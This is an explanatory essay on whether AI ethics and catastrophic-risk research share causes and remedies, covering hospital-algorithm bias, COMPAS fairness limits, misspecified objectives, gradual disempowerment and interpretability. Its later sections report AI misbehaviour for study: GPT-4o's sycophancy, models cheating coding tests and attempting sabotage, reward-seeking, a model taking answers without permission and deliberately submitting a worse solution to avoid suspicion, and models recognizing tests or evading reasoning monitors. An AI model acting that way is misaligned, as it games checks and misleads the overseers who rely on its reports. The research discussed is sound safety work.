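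Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the boosters fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, whereas the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude benchmark, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He would treat that as the most risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everyone.

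This argument is persuasive as a reason to study the risk, but it is harder to use as a rule for allowing or banning a technology. Airlines can show that they meet their standard because they have made hundreds of millions of flights. No developer could have a similar record for a new kind of AI, so a strict reading would forbid every new system. The comparison with hospitals also supports less than a ban, since doctors give a cheap test to everyone with chest pain but don't operate on all of them. For AI, the equivalent of the cheap test is research, monitoring and outside inspections.

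Price's argument also relies on multiplying small probabilities by huge losses. Philosophers have several objections to this, the best known being "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today. You don't believe it, but the stranger can always raise the promised reward until the expected gain outweighs the loss of your wallet. A method that any liar can exploit this way must be faulty. Price concedes that the worry is reasonable, but answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

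One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how people divide up time. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years comes to about one in 35,000 on any day, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold every morning would always ignore it.

Another objection is that a tiny chance of harm may be offset by a tiny chance of benefit. Advanced AI might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a similar chance of preventing it, say by finding a defence against a plague. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell which is larger, so the calculation gives no guidance. Like the comparison with Pascal's wager, these objections have little force against people such as Hubinger, whose estimates aren't small.

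### Existential risk that accumulates

Everything so far has assumed that present harms and existential catastrophe are separate events, one certain and the other possible. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and co-author of the study of the four modes, challenges this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In the usual account, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence destroys humanity or its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms build up and interact, weakening society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and the loss of trust and rights, most of which AI ethics scholars already study.

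One such pathway might begin with forged videos, which become so common that people stop believing genuine ones, including official reports of election results. At the same time, automation reduces wages and the taxes on them, so governments spend less on power grid security. Protests follow, and governments respond with AI surveillance, which makes citizens less willing to cooperate with officials. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity in several countries. Few people believe the authorities' account, forged evidence points to a nuclear-armed rival, and the blackout leads to a war from which civilisation doesn't recover.

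The harms matter here because they remove safeguards that would normally stop a shock from spreading. Suppose the blackout leads to war only if four safeguards all fail: secure grids, trusted news, calm diplomacy and public cooperation. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, all four fail once in 10,000 such blackouts. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50%, all four fail once in 16. No single harm has come close to causing a catastrophe, but together they have made one 625 times more likely. (The figures are invented, and real safeguards would probably fail together more often than this.)

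If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some present harms and some existential risks share a cause and a remedy, which is the kind of evidence that could show there is one problem. For example, protecting the news from forgery would reduce both present harm and the chance of collapse. But this applies only to harms that weaken safeguards. A biased mortgage program is a serious injustice, but correcting it would do little to stop a blackout from becoming a war unless such programs were so widespread that whole communities had lost faith in public institutions. The accumulative hypothesis also does not replace the decisive one, because trusted news and a secure grid would make a society more resilient without making a superintelligence safe.

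### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They work on catastrophic risk, but their scenario requires neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor a machine that plots against people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because of laws, votes and consumer choice, and partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers, who are also their customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a ruler who treats them badly enough may face strikes, emigration or disobedience. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, each system loses a reason to look after people.

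Changes in one system then speed up changes in the others. Businesses that rely on AI grow richer and lobby for rules that suit them. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens because oil funds them. AI-made news and entertainment can make all of this seem normal. People might eventually be unable to reverse these changes, even if no company or dictator had tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues count such a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, whether or not it ends in extinction.

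Kulveit and colleagues' scenario resembles Kasirzadeh's but doesn't depend on present harms. Each step could benefit those involved, as when a hospital replaces its billing clerks with AI and cuts its patients' bills. The usual remedies of AI ethics might even speed up the process, because employers and governments will adopt a fair, accurate and transparent program sooner than a biased one. Within AI ethics, the scenario is closer to Seth Lazar's concern with who holds power and how they use it, which also covers the welfare office whose decisions nobody can challenge. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people still have and to limit the decisions AI makes without them. Someone who cared only about democratic accountability might ask for much the same.

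### Do societies recover?

Societies have recovered from catastrophes and corrected slow harms, which is a serious objection to both accounts. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in a few years, and Europe recovered. Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 and among the world's richest countries a generation later. Governments banned leaded petrol after it had damaged children's brains for decades. Anyone who predicts that AI's harms will build up until nobody can reverse them has to explain why people won't notice and respond, as they usually have.

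Part of the explanation may be how those recoveries happened. After the Black Death, many surviving labourers could demand higher wages because landowners could not farm without them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will take away this bargaining power. Germany and Japan rebuilt with help from a country whose own cities were intact, and such help may not be available if AI disrupts every country at once. Speed matters as well. The worldwide ban on leaded petrol came about a century after the fuel was introduced, whereas METR measures the doubling time of AI's abilities in months. If Naam is right that progress in real workplaces is much slower than the tests suggest, societies will have more time to adapt and the objection will be stronger.

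The historical record is also biased, because no one would survive to record a human extinction. Still, it contains so many recoveries from enormous shocks that we should consider a collapse without recovery unlikely. This is stronger evidence against Kasirzadeh's pathway, which requires a final disaster, than against gradual disempowerment, which may involve no disaster to recover from and no obvious moment to respond. Some oil-rich autocracies, for example, have kept their citizens out of power for generations without collapsing.

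Another advantage of Kulveit and colleagues' account is that people can check it before it is too late. If they are right, workers' share of national income should fall as AI spreads, and so should the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Many governments already publish both figures.

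## Whether misspecified objectives explain both, and what agency adds

The accumulative hypothesis connects some present harms to existential catastrophe through their consequences. People who think the two fields share one problem more often point to a common cause. On this view, a biased hospital program and an AI agent that escapes control both pursue a misspecified objective. Catastrophic-risk researchers already rely on this idea when, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini note, they cite cases where researchers accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour to show how an AI system's goals could come to conflict with human flourishing.

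### A hospital program that predicted costs

Large American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example of a type of software that the industry applies to roughly 200 million people a year. They had access to its input data, its scores and the target its makers had trained it to predict, which outside researchers rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

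Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The makers had excluded race from the data. The bias came from having the program predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, a target chosen because insurers record costs precisely and sick people usually cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices.

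The program predicted costs well, as it was designed to. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median. An auditor who checked only costs would have found almost no bias. More data might not have helped. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that adding a variable can make such a program worse if the variable has opposite relationships with the target and the outcome people care about. Living far from a hospital, for instance, might go with lower costs but greater need.

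To measure the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on each patient's actual health, which isn't known in advance. To see what a real program could do, they trained three new programs in the same way, again without using race, and changed only the target.

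| What the program predicts | Black share of the top 3% of patients | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to illness almost doubled the Black share. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

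*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* calls the fault "a misalignment between target and proxy", which is close to how an alignment researcher would put it. But the case also supports AI ethics scholars' view that such failures stem from an unequal society. Cost was a poor measure of need because equally sick people did not get equal care. If they had, the same target would have done Black patients little harm. Choosing cost as the target made the program reflect that inequality, and the inequality determined who was harmed.

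### How much a wrong target can cost

The hospital program could do only limited damage because it was allocating a fixed number of places. Catastrophic-risk researchers worry about losses that have no such limit. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when a wrong target leads to limited or unlimited losses. In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, but gives a machine a target that includes only some of them.

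A small invented example shows the idea. Suppose a machine divides 12 units of a resource among three goods, *a*, *b* and *c*, and their value to people is

*V* = √*a* + √*b* + √*c*.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, so the best division is 4 units each, which gives *V* = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the designers leave out *c*, perhaps because it is hard to measure, and tell the machine to maximise √*a* + √*b*, it puts 6 units each into *a* and *b* and none into *c*. *V* is then 2√6, or about 4.9, so people lose about 18% of the value they could have had.

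If natural logarithms replace the square roots, so that *V* = ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, the best division is still 4 units each, and the machine still moves everything out of *c*. But the logarithm of *c* falls without limit as *c* approaches zero, so no amount of *a* and *b* can make up for the absence of good *c*, which is now like food or breathable air.

The table follows the machine from a starting point where *a* and *b* have 1 unit each and *c* has 10.

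| Units left in *c* | Units in *a* and in *b* | Machine's score (√*a* + √*b*) | True value with square roots | True value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.00 | 5.16 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.69 | 5.69 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 4.88 | 5.19 | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 5.9995 | 4.90 | 4.93 | −3.32 |
| 0 | 6 | 4.90 | 4.90 | No lower limit |

People do better at first, because *c* had more than its share. Someone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the target was good. The machine's score never falls, so it doesn't reflect the later decline.

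Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Roughly, suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or intolerable, and that at least one neglected good can fall far enough. Then pursuing any fixed target that leaves something out will eventually push people's welfare below any given level, whichever goods the target includes and however the machine pursues it. In one of their examples, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these they put in the target, the total value of all four rises at first but ends up below where it began.

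The same mechanism can therefore cause a small loss or an unlimited one, depending on whether people can do without what the target omits and how far the system can push the target. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, focus on the system's ability. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its target, have been harmless, but they say this is because the systems were not very capable. A robot that moves at random, for example, falls over and lies there, doing neither good nor harm.

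Marklund and colleagues ask readers to imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted. A superintelligent agent rewarded for few outages and good test results could find extreme ways to score well. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective based only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To prevent this, the designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Similarly, people would do well to stop the machine in the table at its second row.

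A small error in the target can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a target that rewards reaching a goal but also gives a little reward for a step towards it. A student might earn £1,000 for passing an exam, which is possible about once a year, and get another £50 from their parents for each day in the library. A student who cared only about money would live in the library and never sit the exam, since a year there pays £18,250. Similarly, an AI agent that got a small reward for gathering resources might keep gathering them and never use them.

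These theorems assume that the target stays fixed, but real designers change theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, people can keep revising the target and keep gaining, provided the machine does not hinder the revisions. The hospital program trivially met that last condition, since its manufacturer could retrain it. Loss of control means that a system does not meet it, so the two harms could start with the same error and differ in whether anyone can correct it.

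### Flattery as a training error

A language model's target is harder to write down than a hospital's. Companies combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025 OpenAI got the mixture wrong in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users instead of helping them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

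The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the terms of the invented example, the target included approval but partly left out users' long-term interests.

OpenAI reported that the update did well in automatic tests and that a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, users' approval, so it was as unlikely to reveal the flaw as an audit of costs was to reveal the hospital program's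 bias.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, began reversing it the following Monday and finished in about a day. The episode is good evidence for a common cause. Bad advice to vulnerable people is a harm that AI ethics scholars study, and here it came from a kind of reinforcement learning error that catastrophic-risk researchers had long studied in game-playing programs. The episode also suggests why such errors have not been catastrophic so far. Users and staff could see what was wrong, and nothing prevented OpenAI from restoring the old version.

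### When a narrow fault spreads

Flattery is roughly what one would expect from a reward for approval. Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger result of training in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, which the original model answered normally. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that it depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

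Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, so their experiment does not involve a misspecified objective. An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 does. They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training where it could earn reward by cheating, for instance by making a test pass without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, including of the code for the study itself. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable.

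If this result is general, a flaw as ordinary as a coding test that can be passed by cheating could produce the behaviour that catastrophic-risk researchers fear. But it may not be general. Sid Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with models whose weights are public. They got consistent cheating but only partly reproduced the wider misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without the severe effects when reinforcement learning was the only training. The Anthropic team's earlier step of teaching its model about cheating may therefore have mattered a great deal.

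### Models that work out what the grader rewards

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and a capable model may learn to reason about the grader itself. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking. A well-known program hacked its reward in a boat-racing game by going round in circles, which scored more than finishing the race, but it had no notion of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking language model might behave as intended for the wrong reason. It might notice that it could rig the tests for a coding task, but do the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating.

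Observation alone can't identify a reward-seeker, because it acts like an aligned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and the users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. A reward-seeker should do what the grader prefers in both cases.

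Most of the tests concerned trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where a model has little other reason to prefer one option. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little over training when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leaders. In a further test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and had to break that promise to complete its task. The table shows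 how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was breaking the promise at about the higher rate before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, so its good conduct depended on what it expected to earn reward. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI has published, before and after training it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

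In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. Their results show that training can produce reward-seeking in a leading company's model, but they do not show how common it is in models released after safety training.

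In December 2026, researchers from four organisations proposed a theory of why such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more common and reports tests on several models.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training tasks are more varied. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trains for 10,000 rounds on 10 kinds of task, each with its own useful trick. Each trick is reinforced in about 1,000 rounds. With 1,000 kinds of task, each trick is reinforced in only about 10. But the habit of working out what the grader checks can be reinforced in all 10,000 rounds in either case. In the simplified mathematical model behind the hypothesis, enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

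This changes the argument about misspecified objectives. The hospital program's makers could correct their mistake by choosing a better target. A reward-seeker may get full reward on a better target too, in which case training would not remove the habit. Højmark and colleagues mention two older cases in which the designers' target was also sound but the system learned something else. One program was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, but learned to run to the right. Another was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. The pneumonia case shows that this kind of failure also occurs in ordinary medical software, so the two fields share another cause besides misspecified objectives.

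Opinions differ about how dangerous reward-seekers would be. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that they are more likely than AI systems with a secret long-term plan, and easier to defend against. Copies of a reward-seeker don't generally share a goal, since each cares only about its own reward, and many would settle for something easy to provide. But Redwood Research also expects that vastly superhuman versions would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

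### When a system does what its owner wants

Misspecified objectives are mistakes, so they can't explain the many harms from AI that involve no mistake. Suppose an employer buys software that reads staff messages to identify trade union supporters. The software finds the right people and the employer sacks them, so making it more accurate would only cause more harm.

Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit provide useful terms for such cases in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals. It is socially aligned if it also serves the wider society, including people whose interests the operator may have no reason to consider. The employer's software is directly aligned but socially misaligned, much as a factory can serve its owner efficiently while poisoning a river.

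If the employer's goal counts as misspecified because it differs from what society wants, then every harm counts as a misspecified objective, and the phrase no longer identifies a cause. Using it this way would also hide a difference in remedies. The manufacturer of the hospital program was willing to change the program's target when researchers showed what was wrong. The employer already knows what the software does and would refuse to change it, so stopping the employer takes a law, a court or a strong union.

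AI ethics scholars most often object that alignment research doesn't settle whose intentions an AI should follow. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that making an AI do what somebody intends doesn't help if the intention is bad, and that this goal assumes people agree on what the intention should be. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes AI ethics scholars as asking whose values and interests an objective represents, and alignment researchers as trying to make a system stick to it.

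Even the hospital program raises this question. Obermeyer and colleagues say the choice to predict cost seems reasonable, because the care programmes exist partly to save money. A manager who cared only about savings might have seen no mistake in it.

These cases weaken the claim that one cause explains everything, but they do little to justify separating the two fields, because catastrophic-risk researchers also worry about AI systems that obey their owners, as the table shows.

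| | The system misses its owner's goal | The system does what its owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| **Present harm** | Biased hospital program, sycophantic GPT-4o | Software that identifies union supporters |
| **Possible catastrophe** | AI agent that escapes its operators' control | AI that helps a terrorist design a plague, or keeps a dictator in power permanently |

The columns differ by cause, but the division between the two communities is closer to the division between the rows. An engineer who prevents sycophancy may have more to offer a colleague who studies loss of control than either has to offer a lawyer who fights workplace surveillance. The lawyer may have much in common with someone who tries to prevent an AI-backed dictatorship.

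### What agency adds

A hospital can check its risk program by running old patient records through it. The program scores a record the same way during an audit as on any other day, because nothing in it represents whether it is being audited. If the test patients resemble the patients the program is used on, the audit is a reliable guide to how the program will perform.

Language models may not offer that assurance. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

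Højmark and colleagues met the same difficulty, which is partly why they changed the models' beliefs by training them on documents. When researchers state the grader's preference in a prompt, a model may treat it as a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in one case and submitted the code that users would prefer. Højmark and colleagues also describe an incident that Anthropic reported, in which a version of its Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

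Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of this. Anthropic instead monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

A machine doesn't need much agency to behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected laboratory conditions and reduced the emissions of diesel cars only under those conditions. Investigators could find the software and the people responsible. If a language model learns to recognize tests through training, nobody has decided to cheat and there is no line of code to find.

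Suppose, using invented figures, that one new model in ten is a reward-seeker and that an aligned model passes a certain safety test 95% of the time. If reward-seekers don't recognise the test and pass only 20% of the time, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being a reward-seeker. If they do recognise it and also pass 95% of the time, the chance is still 10%, so a pass gives no evidence about whether the model is a reward-seeker.

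Agency therefore meets the condition for a difference that matters, since it changes how researchers must work. But it separates the two fields only if agency begins roughly where AI ethics ends. Alan Chan and colleagues reject that view in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a 2023 FAccT paper. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four properties that increase it. The table gives a rough judgement of how far three of the systems already described have these properties.

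| Property | Hospital risk program | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | AI coding agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: the system gets a goal without instructions on how to reach it | Very little | Some | A great deal |
| Directness of impact: it affects the world without a person in between | Automatic for the top 3% of patients, otherwise through doctors | Mostly through what users do with its answers | Changes files and runs programs itself |
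| Goal-directedness: its makers designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective | Predicts one number | Trained on several reward signals | Trained to pass tests |
| Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time | None | Little | Over tasks that would take a person hours or days |

Chan and colleagues connect AI systems' growing agency to harms that AI ethics scholars already study, including the loss of people's collective power to decide and slow or society-wide effects that often fall on marginalised people. They also insist that recognising a system's agency does not excuse the people who built it. This answers a common worry among AI ethics scholars that talk of agents lets companies blame their machines. The Gradient's essay similarly points out that an AI can threaten a power grid only if people decide to connect it to one.

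Having a person decide how to act on a system's output may be weak protection, even with the least agentic system in the table. Doctors decided whether to enrol patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, and they could see the patients' records. Black patients made up 19.2% of everyone enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

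The systems that AI ethics scholars audit can probably already recognise when they are being tested. The Gradient's essay reports that when ChatGPT and Claude were asked to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, one called her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both made her shy and studious. The models had been trained not to use racial slurs, but an ordinary request still brought out the stereotype. A newer model might recognise a standard questionnaire about bias, answer it perfectly and then write the same character into a user's story. Someone who audits chatbots for racism would then need a test that the model can't tell from normal use, just as a researcher on loss of control does.

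## Whether methods built for one serve the other

If many methods worked for both fields, such as tests that a model can't tell from normal use, the fields would share remedies even where their harms have different causes. People who expect little sharing usually argue from tractability, meaning how far extra research is likely to go toward solving a problem.

Researchers can measure a present harm and try again if a repair fails, as with the hospital program, but a catastrophe that kills everyone allows no second try. Some optimists point out that developers can still get many tries on the way to superintelligence, because a model that behaves well can help train and monitor a slightly more capable successor. These tries teach developers something only if failures show, and a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards may hide them. Trying again also has limits for present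 harms, because fairness has an obstacle that no amount of data removes.

### The limits of a fair score

The COMPAS program scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with such a score reoffended.

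Both sides' numbers were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a program whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both must have different error rates for them. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants. In each group, the program catches 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it labels high risk do reoffend.

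| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| People who don't | 500 | 600 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 (60%) | 240 (60%) |
| Others labelled high risk | 200 (40%) | 160 (27%) |
| Share of high-risk labels that prove correct | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The program labels 40% of the people in group A who won't reoffend as high-risk, compared with 27% in group B. Suppose its makers lower group A's rate to 27%, so that the program wrongly labels 133 people instead of 200. If it still catches 300 reoffenders in group A, 69% of the people it labels high-risk there will reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, which gives judges a reason to read the same label differently. If the makers instead keep that share at 60% in both groups, the program can catch only 200 of group A's reoffenders, or 40%, while it still catches 60% of group B's.

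Chouldechova's general rule is

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*),

where *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *PPV* is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct and *FNR* is the share of reoffenders the program misses. In the example, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 for both groups. But *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 for group A and two-thirds for group B, so the false positive rates have to differ. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

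Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. Their three conditions were that a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in each group, that people who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't should too. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

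More research can't remove this limit, but a legislature can still decide which error is worse. It also matters how the score is used. Chouldechova notes that some programs identify high-risk people to help them, and a mistaken label does much less harm there than when it lengthens a sentence. The rates themselves are also open to question. Such data usually record new arrests, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap comes from policing. This would repeat the hospital program's mistake, using arrests to measure crime as that program used costs to measure illness.

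Critics also question the tractability of AI ethics, because engineers who receive a call for justice or inclusivity may have no idea what to change in a model's design or training. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, calls this the "Scoping Argument". The complaint is fair when recommendations are vague, but some good remedies don't involve changing the model. A welfare office can give its clients a right of appeal without changing its software, and whether it does so depends on politics, as Hinton's treaty against a machine takeover would.

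### Would the tool help a car?

In a reply to Paul Christiano's post *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Stephen Casper agreed that bland, over-cautious chatbots might give alignment a bad name, but he couldn't imagine people making near-term AI go very well without developing tools and laws that they could reuse for larger dangers. Safe self-driving cars need systems that cope with unusual situations and notice when something is wrong. Good recommender systems have to separate what people want from what they seem to want. Laws against AI weapons and discriminatory software would set precedents, and the offices that enforce them could also delay the release of a catastrophically dangerous system.

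Christiano gave his own work on mechanistic anomaly detection, a search for unusual reasoning inside models, as a counterexample. He thought it would make little sense as a project on car crashes. Casper, who works on interpretability, was surprised and asked why a tool that worked on a superintelligence would not work on a car.

Christiano replied that his team had two failures in mind. In the first, a model might understand the world very differently from us and answer questions by predicting what a person would say instead of reporting what is true. Its answers would then be wrong in the worst possible case, when it had a plan that would fool people permanently. Carmakers don't face this problem, because they can check what was really on the road. In the second failure, a model knows people are evaluating it and behaves differently once it thinks it is free to act. Christiano hoped that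 both were special cases of a broader problem, so that his methods would help elsewhere too, but he wasn't sure that realistic car failures were examples of it.

Casper answered that any misaligned model has a bug, meaning that some set of inputs makes it do bad things. A method that finds well-hidden bugs ought to find ordinary ones too, and he struggled to think of a tool that could find only hidden ones. Another reader suggested a lie detector for AI, which would check whether a model's output matches its knowledge. The reader argued that this would be no use for self-driving cars, because a car that crashes isn't usually hiding an ability to drive safely. Casper pointed out that the detector works by comparing a model's internal activity on contrasting inputs, and that researchers could use the same comparison to look for other things. The reader replied that work making such comparisons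 more reliable in general would help with cars, but work exploiting some special property of truth would not. Casper accepted this and thought they had found the crux of their disagreement.

Casper and Christiano ended up fairly close. Christiano had already agreed with the most important claims in Casper's post, and both hoped general methods would transfer. They still differed over emphasis, because Christiano was working on the special cases.

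Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models that assess job applicants. Telling a model not to discriminate had worked in simple tests, but it failed once they added realistic details, and the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This usually reduced the bias to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of performance. Interpretability is a speciality of catastrophic-risk research, and here it reduced a bias that instructions had failed to prevent.

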